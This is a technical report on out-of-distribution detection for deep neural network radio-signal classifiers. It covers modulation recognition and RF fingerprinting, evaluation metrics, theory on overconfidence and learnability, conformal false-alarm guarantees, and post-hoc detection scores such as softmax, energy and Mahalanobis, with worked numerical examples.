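# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs in deep radio-signal classifiers, and why it matters for security

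## Radio-signal classifiers and the inputs they were not trained on

Out-of-distribution detection for radio signals means recognising that a received signal differs from the examples a classifier was trained on. The classifier is a deep neural network, a chain of simple numerical operations whose settings are adjusted during training until its outputs match the labels on the examples. Engineers use such networks to identify how a signal carries its data, which device sent it, or whether it is a legitimate transmission. The network can only choose from a fixed list of answers, so it gives one of them even to a signal that fits none, often with high confidence. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the label to find a jammer or keep unauthorised devices off a network.

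### From antenna to class probabilities

A transmitter sends bits by modulation, which turns them into changes in the amplitude, frequency or phase of a carrier wave. In QPSK (quadrature phase-shift keying), each pair of bits selects one of four phases. In 16-QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation), each group of four bits selects one of sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. Engineers draw these options as points in a plane and call the set of points a constellation. Each point is a complex number with an in-phase part, I, and a quadrature part, Q.

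The signal that arrives is not the signal that left. Erpek, O'Shea and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications*, describe the main causes: buildings and vehicles reflect the wave, so several delayed copies arrive together (multipath fading); the oscillators in the two radios drift apart, which makes the constellation spin; and the receiver adds thermal noise. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FSOS-AMC*, put this in one line:

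x(n) = s(n) \* h(n) + w(n)

Here s is the sent signal, h describes how the channel changes it on the way, such as through fading and echoes, and w is noise. The asterisk stands for convolution, which adds up the delayed and weakened copies of s. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels.

The receiver measures x at regular intervals and stores an I value and a Q value each time. The network's input is a table of N samples, with two rows and N columns. In RadioML 2016.10a, a widely used simulated dataset of eleven modulations, N is 128. Erpek and colleagues describe a set of eleven modulations with roughly eight samples per symbol (one transmitted constellation point), and at that rate 128 samples cover about sixteen symbols. Sixteen symbols can include at most 16 of the 64 points in a 64-QAM constellation, so even a very good classifier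 works from partial evidence. Longer inputs are also common. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) uses 512 samples and scales each input to the same total energy, so that the classifier can't use overall signal strength as a clue.

Inside the network, early layers slide small filters along the samples and later layers combine the results into a list of numbers, the features. The last layer converts the features into one number per class, the logit z. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

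p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax function gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. A closed-set classifier reports the class with the highest probability. The probabilities always add up to one over the listed classes, which leaves none for a signal from outside the list. So 0.936 is at best the probability that the first class is correct, assuming the signal belongs to one of the three.

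### What the classifiers are for

Modulation classification identifies the scheme a signal uses to carry its bits. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, formulate it as choosing among a predefined set of hypotheses in the presence of nuisance parameters, such as fading and timing and frequency offsets, which change the signal but not its modulation. The label helps a receiver demodulate an unfamiliar transmission and helps a network operator trace interference. Zhang and colleagues also list finding unauthorised signals and, in military use, detecting abnormal ones. Accuracy on the predefined classes can be excellent. Erpek and colleagues report a network that reached 99.8% at high SNR on examples of 1,024 samples, but that figure does not measure how the network handles a modulation missing from its training data.

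RF fingerprinting, or transmitter classification, identifies individual devices. Even two radios of the same model sending the same waveform produce slightly different signals because of imperfections in their hardware. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi point out that these differences provide evidence of identity beyond the identifiers in the communication protocol, which is why fingerprinting appeals to designers of wireless authentication. Liu's 2021 Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Secure and Reliable Deep Learning in Signal Processing*, describes another use. Where several services share a band, fingerprinting can identify secondary users who break the sharing rules and interfere with the primary users. Handling unknown inputs is central to an authentication system's purpose, because its list of authorised devices is short and excludes all other transmitters.

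Classifiers are also used to tell legitimate users from interference or jammers. A secondary user of a band must recognise the licensed primary user, such as a television broadcaster, and stay silent while it transmits. Oyedare, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Interference Suppression Using Deep Learning*, mention interference from baby monitors, wireless speakers and garage-door openers in the Wi-Fi bands, and from rogue users who interfere on purpose. *Fast Wireless Foundation Models with Early-Exits* (2026) describes a typical classifier for this task, which sorts windows of 128 I/Q samples from Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and 802.15.4 (a standard for low-power devices) into 15 classes. A jammer with its own waveform belongs to none of these classes, but a closed-set classifier must still assign it to one.

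Engineers have usually trained a separate model for each set of modulations or each channel condition, which limits how well the models carry over to new settings, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks* (2026). In a newer approach that the survey covers, engineers train one large model on unlabelled radio data, then adapt it to modulation classification, fingerprinting and other tasks using few labels. This may help with unfamiliar channels, but an adapted classifier that must choose from a fixed list of classes still cannot report that a signal belongs to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Wireless Multimodal Foundation Models for 6G ISAC* (2026) calls research on detecting such signals "nascent" compared with its counterpart in computer vision, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation* (2025)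 notes that the wireless research has mainly dealt with transmitter identification and modulation recognition.

### Two ways of being unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this with a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is its class. This distribution can change in two ways.

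In a new-class shift, also called a semantic shift, both the set of classes and the inputs change. If a network trained on BPSK, QPSK and 16-QAM receives a signal in GFSK, a frequency-shift scheme, every label it can give is wrong. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change. If the same network learned QPSK from outdoor recordings and the radio then moves indoors, where more reflections reach the antenna, "QPSK" is still the right label for those signals, but the network may misclassify them. Erpek and colleagues use this move to illustrate why training data stop matching the signals a radio receives.

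Which of the two applies depends on the task as well as the signal. A new unit of a familiar Wi-Fi radio belongs to a new class for a fingerprinting network, but its transmissions may be ordinary inputs for a modulation classifier.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi want both kinds of shift flagged in fingerprinting, including a known transmitter on a new frequency or through a different receiver, because the network's answer could be unreliable in either case. Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial because a good classifier should cope with changed conditions, and they note that most research focuses on new classes. They partly resolve the disagreement by defining OOD detection as finding inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. Under that definition, whether to flag covariate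 shift depends on how much harm a refusal would do. A modulation classifier in a moving vehicle would be of little use if it raised an alarm on every new street, but an authentication system might reasonably reject a genuine device that it cannot verify and require another proof of identity.

No two recordings are identical, so a small difference does not always make an input out-of-distribution. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi exclude changes that the network handles correctly. The designer therefore partly decides where the boundary of the distribution lies, and it can differ between two experiments on the same recordings.

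### Neighbouring problems

Open-set recognition is the problem most closely related to OOD detection. An open-set classifier must name the known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones. Zhang and colleagues formulate this as a choice among N known modulations plus an extra class, N + 1, for everything else. Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition as essentially the same problem as detecting new-class shift. The two fields differ mostly in how researchers build their tests. In open-set recognition they usually withhold some classes from a single dataset, whereas in OOD detection they treat one dataset as known and others as unknown. In radio, signals from another dataset may also come from another receiver or simulator, so a detector can score well by detecting that change instead of the new class.

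Anomaly detection treats everything normal as one group. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when a receiver's signals look odd, without naming any modulation or device. Outlier detection searches a complete collection for items that differ from the rest, often to clean a training set, rather than judging new signals one at a time as they arrive.

Robust training aims for a classifier that still labels a signal QPSK after it passes through the indoor channel, whereas a detector of covariate shift would withhold the label. A system can use both, with robust training to widen the range of conditions the classifier handles and a detector to flag inputs outside that range. The term "OOD" can mislead, because some papers apply it to a dataset when they only test how well a pretrained model transfers to it. *Fast Wireless Foundation Models with Early-Exits* uses the term this way, and its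 results on "OOD tasks" measure performance on new data or new tasks rather than rejection of unfamiliar signals.

### Measuring a detector

A detector computes an OOD score for each input and compares it with a threshold. In this report, a higher score means a less familiar signal, so the detector accepts inputs that score below the threshold and flags the rest. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi state the same rule, but one of the scores they list, the largest softmax probability, is high for familiar signals and needs a change of sign before the rule works.

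The following invented scores belong to 20 known signals and 5 unknown ones.

| OOD score | Known signals with this score | Unknown signals with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Pairing each of the 5 unknown signals with each of the 20 known signals gives 100 pairs. The unknown signal with score 2 outscores 10 known signals, the one with score 4 outscores 16, and the other three outscore all 20. The unknown signal therefore scores higher in 10 + 16 + 60 = 86 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.86. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

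FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here 95% means 19 of the 20 known signals, so the threshold lies between 5 and 6. Two of the five unknown signals fall below it, so FPR95 is 40% even though the AUROC is a respectable 0.86. For security, FPR95 is usually more informative than AUROC, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the detector raises. At this setting, a receiver that examines 10,000 known signals an hour raises 500 false alarms an hour.

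Papers differ on which class they call positive. Yang and colleagues describe the convention in which known inputs are the positives, and the definition of FPR95 above follows it. If unknown inputs are the positives, FPR95 is the share of known signals that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. In the table, catching at least 95% of the five unknown signals means catching all five, which puts the threshold at 2 and flags 10 of the 20 known signals. FPR95 is then 50% for the same detector and scores. AUROC stays the same if the score's direction is reversed along with the labels. A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, also has two versions, which generally give different values.

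Experiments with withheld classes often come with a figure for openness, which describes the test and not the detector:

openness = 1 − √(2N_train / (N_train + N_test))

N_train is the number of classes used in training, and N_test is the number used in testing, both known and unknown. With 7 known and 4 unknown modulations, N_train is 7 and N_test is 11, so openness is 1 − √(14/18), or about 0.12. Zhang and colleagues train on 6 of the 11 modulations in RadioML 2016.10a and report an openness of 15.98%. They define N_test as the number of known schemes in the test set, but their figure is correct only if N_test counts all 11. In their second experiment, half of the 26 modulations are unknown, yet openness is only 18.35%. Openness is a crude guide to difficulty because it ignores which classes are missing. Withholding 64-QAM from a network that has learned 16-QAM is likely to make a harder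 test than withholding an analogue broadcast format, although openness is the same in both cases.

### The security concern and the evidence on it

Liu's dissertation states the security concern in general terms. Deep learning assumes that test data follow the same distribution as the training data, but the operator of a radio classifier has very little control over what reaches the antenna. Channels change constantly, and attackers can deliberately send fake or irrelevant inputs. Liu describes a network's behaviour on OOD data as "highly unpredictable", warns that failing to detect such data may expose serious security risks, and proposes a detector called FOOD. This argument is about exposure, and what an attacker gains depends on how the rest of the system uses the wrong label.

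Several kinds of evidence help show how much detectors reduce that exposure. Mathematical results can explain why a network is confident on inputs far from its training data, and can prove that no detector succeeds under certain conditions, but they apply only where their assumptions hold. Image benchmarks compare many detectors on the same data, but a ranking on photographs may not hold for I/Q samples.

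Simulated signals let a researcher change the channel and keep everything else fixed. HisarMod2019.1, the second dataset that Zhang and colleagues use, contains 780,000 simulated signals in 26 modulations over five types of channel. But simulations can be unrealistic, and Zhang and colleagues criticise RadioML 2016.10a for representing real multipath poorly. Over-the-air recordings contain real hardware and propagation effects, but researchers lose control of the channel. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can relate performance on a later RadioML set, which has recorded signals, to specific channel conditions. A good result on recordings shows only that a detector worked for the devices, place and days recorded.

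Unlike the results of attack experiments, all of this evidence can come from unknown signals that nobody designed to get past the detector. An AUROC averages over the unknown signals the researchers collected, but an attacker who can try several waveforms needs only one that the detector misses.

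## Theory: why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar signals, and what detection can guarantee

### Softmax only compares the known classes

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give the first class a probability of e²/(e² + 2), or 0.79. Logits of 102, 100 and 100 also give 0.79, because adding 100 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. If the overall level of the logits carried any evidence that the signal belonged to none of the classes, softmax would discard it.

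Better training would not remove the problem, because a classifier's probabilities only compare the classes it has learned. Suppose a network has learned two equally common classes, QPSK and BPSK, and receives a signal that QPSK is 100 times as likely to produce as BPSK. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for QPSK is 100/101, or about 0.99. The result is the same whether the chances of QPSK and BPSK producing the signal are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³², even though in the second case something else almost certainly sent it.

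Large features raise confidence too. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, plus an offset. With offsets of zero, tripling every feature turns logits of (2, 0, 0) into (6, 0, 0) and raises the confidence from 0.79 to 0.995. The features keep the same proportions, so they provide no new evidence that the signal belongs to the first class.

Confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) starts from Hendrycks and Gimpel's observation that well-trained networks tend to give familiar images higher softmax probabilities than unfamiliar ones. But the softmax formula doesn't guarantee this.

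### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a network's confidence approaches certainty as almost any input grows in magnitude. The proof applies to networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It covers the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers.

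The proof starts from a ReLU network being piecewise linear. For any fixed set of units that output zero, the network computes z = Vx + a, where x is the input, z is the vector of class scores, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a vector of offsets. There are finitely many such sets, so they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. From there on, the lead of the top class k over another class l is

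z_k − z_l = α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

where v_k is the row of V for class k. The lead grows steadily with α. If the top class leads each of two rivals by 0.5α, its probability is 0.79 at α = 4 and 0.995 at α = 12, and it tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in that final region, because two classes with identical rows could stay tied. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. They also point out that temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, does not help. A temperature of 1,000 shrinks the lead a thousandfold, but a large enough α restores it.

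In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from all the training examples, every logit is therefore close to zero, and each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find a neural network with the same property.

### What normalisation changes for radio

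Multiplying every I/Q sample by α amplifies the signal. The theorem therefore implies that a ReLU network that receives raw samples will give a near-certain label to almost any waveform, familiar or not, if the gain is high enough. But if engineers first scale each input to the same total energy, x and αx become the same input, so the theorem does not apply directly.

Inputs with an energy of one lie on a sphere of radius one, so no two of them are more than 2 apart. A network with fixed weights cannot produce arbitrarily large logits on such a bounded set, so its confidence has a ceiling below 1. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same point about bounded inputs in general. The ceiling may be too high to help. With eleven classes and a top logit that can exceed each of the others by at most 20, it is 0.99999998.

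Pixel values also have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues scaled up random-noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipped any pixel outside the valid range to the nearest limit. On four image datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Training the networks to give low confidence around noise images cut that share to 3.4% or less on three datasets, but only to 50.2% on the fourth, which consists of house numbers.

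That training did little to help detect unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the AUROC for detecting images from the similar CIFAR-100 was 0.856 before and 0.852 after. An unknown modulation is also likely to resemble the known ones, since it comes through the same receiver and is scaled to the same energy. Softmax therefore probably explains more of radio classifiers' overconfidence than the ReLU theorem does.

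### The ideal test and the missing density

Suppose a designer knows how probable each input x is among known signals, p_ID(x), and among unknown ones, p_OOD(x). The designer will tolerate false alarms on 5% of known signals and wants to catch as many unknown signals as possible. Flagging a small group of inputs around x adds false alarms in proportion to p_ID(x) and detections in proportion to p_OOD(x). The designer should therefore start with the inputs that have the highest likelihood ratio,

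r(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

and continue downwards until the 5% runs out. Any other rule flags some inputs with a lower ratio while accepting others with a higher one. Exchanging them would catch more unknown signals for the same number of false alarms. Statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, add that the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC for a given pair of distributions, because it is the best choice at every false-alarm rate.

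The following invented figures show why the designer needs both densities. They sort received signals into four kinds.

| Kind of signal | Known transmitters | Unknown transmitter A | Unknown transmitter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 10% |

With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the designer can flag only one of kinds 2, 3 and 4. Kind 2 has a ratio of 14 for transmitter A, and flagging it catches 70% of A's signals but only 10% of B's. The known transmitters produce all three kinds equally often, so the designer cannot learn which one to flag from their signals, however many are collected.

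Mondal and Sundaramoorthi explain that in RF fingerprinting, engineers can usually work out the distribution of a network's features on known signals from the training set, but they rarely know the distribution on unknown signals in advance. A designer can instead assume a shape for the unknown distribution. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's framework leads to different detectors depending on whether that assumed shape is Gaussian or Laplace.

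A designer can also flag inputs that have low probability density among known signals. This matches the ideal test only if p_OOD is constant, which depends on how the designer represents the signal. Converting an I/Q sample to amplitude and phase multiplies its density by the amplitude, which can change how inputs rank.

Every score of this kind also has blind spots. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that, under a mild condition, a score computed from the exact density of known signals does no better than chance on some unknown distributions. In one of their examples, two numbers follow independent standard Gaussian distributions, so their joint density depends only on distance from the origin. If the two numbers are the I and Q values of a sample, an unknown source could have the same distribution of distances but send only samples in which I and Q have the same sign. Its density scores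 would have the same distribution as those of the known signals, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Checking the signs would catch this source but miss others. The proof does not show that any real transmitter behaves this way.

### Why density models fail as detectors

Even p_ID is hard to estimate. Deep generative models are networks that learn the distribution of their training data, and some can calculate a density, or likelihood, for any input. A detector that flags inputs with low likelihood can still miss unfamiliar ones. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) describe a model trained on pictures of clothing that assigns higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing. They attribute this to such models mainly learning correlations between neighbouring pixels and general transformations that are not specific to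 clothing.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, offer another possible explanation, that the inputs with the highest density may not be typical. For example, a window of 128 I/Q samples of receiver noise contains 256 numbers, and if each is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the density is highest when all of them are zero. Real windows of noise almost always lie about 16s from that point, since 16 is the square root of 256. A completely silent window would therefore get the highest possible familiarity score, although the receiver almost never records one.

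Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubt that the typical-set explanation accounts for the failures on images. They see no good reason to prefer the typical set to other small sets that contain nearly all the probability. They also find it implausible that a distribution of animals and vehicles could produce a house number, as the explanation requires. They attribute the failures to estimation error, and calculate how little error is enough to cause them.

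Suppose there are a million equally likely known inputs and 10,000 unknown ones that should have no probability. A model wrongly gives the unknown inputs 1% of the total probability, spread evenly. Each unknown input then has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each known one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every unknown input looks more familiar than every known one. Yet the average log-likelihood of known data falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the samples the model generates are still known inputs.

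Their argument only partly carries over to radio. They consider it reasonable to assume that the two image distributions do not overlap, but admit that nobody can test this. In radio, the distributions always overlap, because Gaussian noise gives every waveform some chance of turning into any other. They also prove that no detector can be perfect when the distributions overlap, although the unavoidable error may be negligible at high SNR. With overlap, a worse model can even be the better detector. In one of their experiments, the exact density separated the known images from photographs of faces with an AUROC of 0.96, and a partly trained model of that density reached 0.98.

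### When detection can be learned

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when enough recordings of known signals would produce a good detector. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, using only labelled known data, can get as close as desired to the lowest error its family of classifiers can achieve. The gap between the two errors must also shrink at a single guaranteed rate for all the pairs of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

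If those pairs include every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of classifiers. The main obstacle is overlap between known and unknown signals. Suppose 10% of each fall in a region where the detector can't distinguish them, and it separates the rest perfectly. If a share α of incoming signals is unknown, accepting signals in this region as known gives an error of 0.1α, and flagging them as unknown gives 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better when unknown signals are rare, and flagging is better when they are the majority. The training data contain no unknown signals, so the algorithm can't use them to determine which choice is better.

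Fang and colleagues prove that, for a single known class, any such overlap makes detection unlearnable with standard fully connected ReLU networks, or with detectors that threshold common scores computed from them. This result applies to a detector that only decides whether a noisy signal came from one authorised device. The proof does not work when several known classes overlap one another, as noisy modulations do, and Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some such cases.

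Removing the overlap does not by itself make detection learnable. For the same networks and scores, detection across all non-overlapping pairs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital receivers meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because a window of 128 I/Q samples at 12 bits per number has 2³⁰⁷² possible values.

Detection is learnable under stronger assumptions. If there are finitely many known distributions and the inputs are bounded, it is learnable exactly when one classifier can be nearly optimal on both the known data and every unknown distribution that might appear with them. Detection is also learnable, given a suitable family of classifiers, when a fixed gap separates known from unknown inputs. Images that differ clearly in both content and style may have such a gap. Radio signals in Gaussian noise never have a strict gap, though strong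 signals with very different waveforms come close.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC and again found that no algorithm works for all distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory highly pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that doesn't require the same rate in all cases. However, if the amount of data needed depends on unknown signals, an engineer still can't tell in advance how many recordings are enough.

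### A guarantee on false alarms

It is much easier to guarantee a limit on false alarms. The method is called conformal prediction, and it works with any OOD score. An engineer sets aside n known signals that played no part in training and computes their scores. When a new signal arrives with score S, the engineer calculates

p = (1 + number of set-aside scores that are at least S) / (n + 1)

and flags the signal if p is at most 0.05. With 99 set-aside signals, this means flagging a new signal whose score is among the five highest of the 100.

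The guarantee requires the known signals, old and new, to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. A new known signal is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, or less if there are ties. This holds even if the network is badly trained or the score is poor. A false-alarm limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 set-aside signals, because p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

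The guarantee does not cover missed OOD inputs. A random score meets the 5% limit on flagging known signals but misses 95% of unknown signals.

The limit on false alarms also applies only to the average over all known signals. If 90% of them are QPSK and 10% are 64-QAM, a detector can meet a 5% limit while flagging half of the 64-QAM signals, as long as it never flags QPSK. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating each class separately, which requires more recordings.

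Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in radio. Windows cut from one recording share a channel and a receiver temperature, but later signals may differ in both. If the scores of known signals increase after the receiver moves, the false-alarm rate can rise well above 5%, and the engineer must recalibrate with signals from the new conditions.

### The limit set by noise

Noise limits every detector, including one that knows both distributions exactly. Take the simplest case, in which the known transmitter always sends a waveform u and the unknown one always sends v. Each is a list of numbers, d is the distance between the two lists, and the receiver adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every number. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a received signal x is

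log r(x) = (‖x − u‖² − ‖x − v‖²) / (2s²)

The squared terms in x cancel, so the ratio depends only on how far x lies along the line from u to v. That position is Gaussian with standard deviation s in both cases, with mean 0 for the known transmitter and mean d for the unknown one. The difference between a random unknown position and a random known one is Gaussian with mean d and standard deviation s√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

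best AUROC = Φ(d / (s√2))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The best AUROC that any detector, including a neural network, can achieve from the same samples is about 0.76 at d/s = 1 and 0.98 at d/s = 3. The lowest achievable FPR95 values are about 74% and 9%, so even at an AUROC of 0.98 the ideal detector accepts about one unknown signal in eleven.

Device fingerprints can easily fall in this range. Suppose two radios send the same 512-sample preamble, a fixed sequence at the start of a packet, and their hardware makes the two versions differ by 1% of the signal's amplitude. Then d/s is about 3.2 at an SNR of 20 dB, but only 1.0 at 10 dB. A longer signal helps. If the difference stays at the same level, d grows with the square root of the number of samples, so nine times as many samples would triple d/s.

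These figures assume that the detector knows v. If it knows only u, it can score a signal by its distance from u, but that distance includes noise from every direction instead of along one line. In this simple case, with 128 I/Q samples and d/s = 3, not knowing the OOD density lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to about 0.61.

In practice, the data symbols are random, so a window of 16 QPSK symbols can carry any of 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) sequences, each with its own waveform. Two of these waveforms can be further apart than one of them is from a 16-QAM waveform. The ideal test must average over all the sequences, and usually also over unknown phase, timing and channel. The best AUROC then depends on how much the two averaged distributions overlap, and a single distance d no longer determines it.

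## Detection scores and what image benchmarks show about them

Engineers can't compute the likelihood ratio for real signals, so they build detectors from numbers that a trained network already produces. Some detectors use h, the features that enter the last layer. Others use the logits, which the last layer computes as z_c = w_c·h + b_c for each class c. A detector is post-hoc if it works with a trained classifier without any retraining. Most of the detectors below are post-hoc, and researchers developed nearly all of them on photographs.

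### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest softmax probability. It needs a minus sign so that a higher score means a less familiar input:

S_softmax = −max_c p(class c)

One detection score is the negative of the classifier's top probability, so a higher score means a less familiar input. A signal with a top probability of 0.95 scores −0.95, and one with 0.60 scores −0.60. The score needs no extra computation beyond a sign change, because the classifier already computes the probabilities. It relies on the network being less confident about unfamiliar inputs.

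Liang and colleagues added two steps to this baseline and named the result ODIN. They first divide the logits by a temperature T, often as high as 1,000. For large T, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, so with K classes

max p ≈ (1/K) × (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T)

At high temperature, the ranking depends on how far the top logit exceeds the average logit. For example, suppose one input has logits (5, 4, 0) and another has (3, 1, 1). At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second input is ranked as more familiar. At high temperature the first input is ranked as more familiar, because its top logit is 2 above its average, while the second input's is only 1.33 above.

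The second step changes the input slightly before classifying it again:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_c p(class c))

Each number in the input moves by ε in the direction that raises the top probability. This helps detection if the top probability rises more for known inputs than for unknown ones. The method requires a forward pass through the network, a backward pass to find the gradient, and another forward pass.

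In an early test on a network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the share of unknown images accepted when 95% of known images are accepted (FPR95) from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept the classes for tuning and testing separate and excluded some older test sets whose resized images had obvious artefacts. In its CIFAR-10 test with similar-looking unknown images, ODIN's AUROC was 0.829, below the baseline's 0.880. *RankOOD* (2025) lists the same AUROCs, with FPR95 values of 76% for ODIN and 48% for the baseline. The network also differed from the one in the early test, so the stricter protocol may not explain the whole change.

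The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

S_energy = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Logits of (2, 0, 0) give an energy score of −2.24 and logits of (102, 100, 100) give −102.24, although their softmax probabilities are identical. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2022) motivates the score in the usual way, by treating exp(−S_energy) as proportional to the density of known inputs. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, because a network could add a different constant to all the logits of each input, which would change the energy scores but not the training loss. Each network therefore needs to be tested to see whether energy separates known from unknown inputs.

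### Scores from distances

For the Mahalanobis score, an engineer runs the training signals through the network and averages the features of each class to get a mean μ_c. The engineer also computes one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean, adjusted for that variation:

S_Mahalanobis = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

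The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, described by the covariance matrix Σ. A deviation counts for less in a direction where known signals vary a lot. Σ takes little storage (262,144 entries for 512 features), but small errors in it can change the score a lot, because Σ⁻¹ gives a huge weight to any direction in which known signals barely vary.

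A variant, the relative Mahalanobis score, fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. This removes much of the distance that isn't specific to any class.

The nearest-neighbour score does not assume that features follow a Gaussian distribution. An engineer scales every feature vector to length one, stores the vectors of the training signals, and uses the distance from a new signal to its k-th closest stored vector as the score. The training set must cover the conditions in which known signals will be received, since a QPSK signal from a new channel may have no close neighbours. The main drawback is memory use. The stored vectors for 1.2 million training images, with 2,048 features each and four bytes per number, occupy about 10 GB. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a detector that keeps training features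 is open to privacy attacks.

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed in 2016 for open-set recognition, adds an "unknown" class to the softmax. For each known class, an engineer measures how far the logits of correctly classified training examples lie from their class average and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. For a new input, this distribution gives a number u_c between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the input is further from class c than almost any training example was. OpenMax then moves part of each logit to the unknown class:

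z′_c = z_c(1 − u_c),  z′_unknown = Σ_c z_c u_c

If the logits are (6, 1, 0), and u is 0.9 for the first class and 0 for the others, the new logits are (0.6, 1, 0), with 5.4 for the unknown class. Softmax then gives the unknown class a probability of 0.98, which serves as the OOD score. The score depends heavily on the fit to the largest distances, which are few by definition.

### A case where the scores disagree

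An invented classifier has two classes, QPSK and 16-QAM, and two features. Its logits equal its features, to keep the arithmetic short. The mean features are (6, 2) for QPSK signals and (2, 6) for 16-QAM signals. In both classes, the first feature has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis score is therefore the squared deviation from the class mean in the first feature plus a quarter of the squared deviation in the second.

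| Signal | Features | Softmax score | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known QPSK | (6, 4) | −0.881 | −6.13 | 1 |
| Unknown A | (3, 0) | −0.953 | −3.05 | 10 |
| Unknown B | (10, 2) | −0.9997 | −10.00 | 16 |

The softmax score ranks both unknown signals as more familiar than the known one. Signal A has weak features, but its two logits differ by 3, while the known signal's differ by only 2. The energy score ranks A correctly because both of A's logits are low, but it ranks B wrongly because B has one very large feature.

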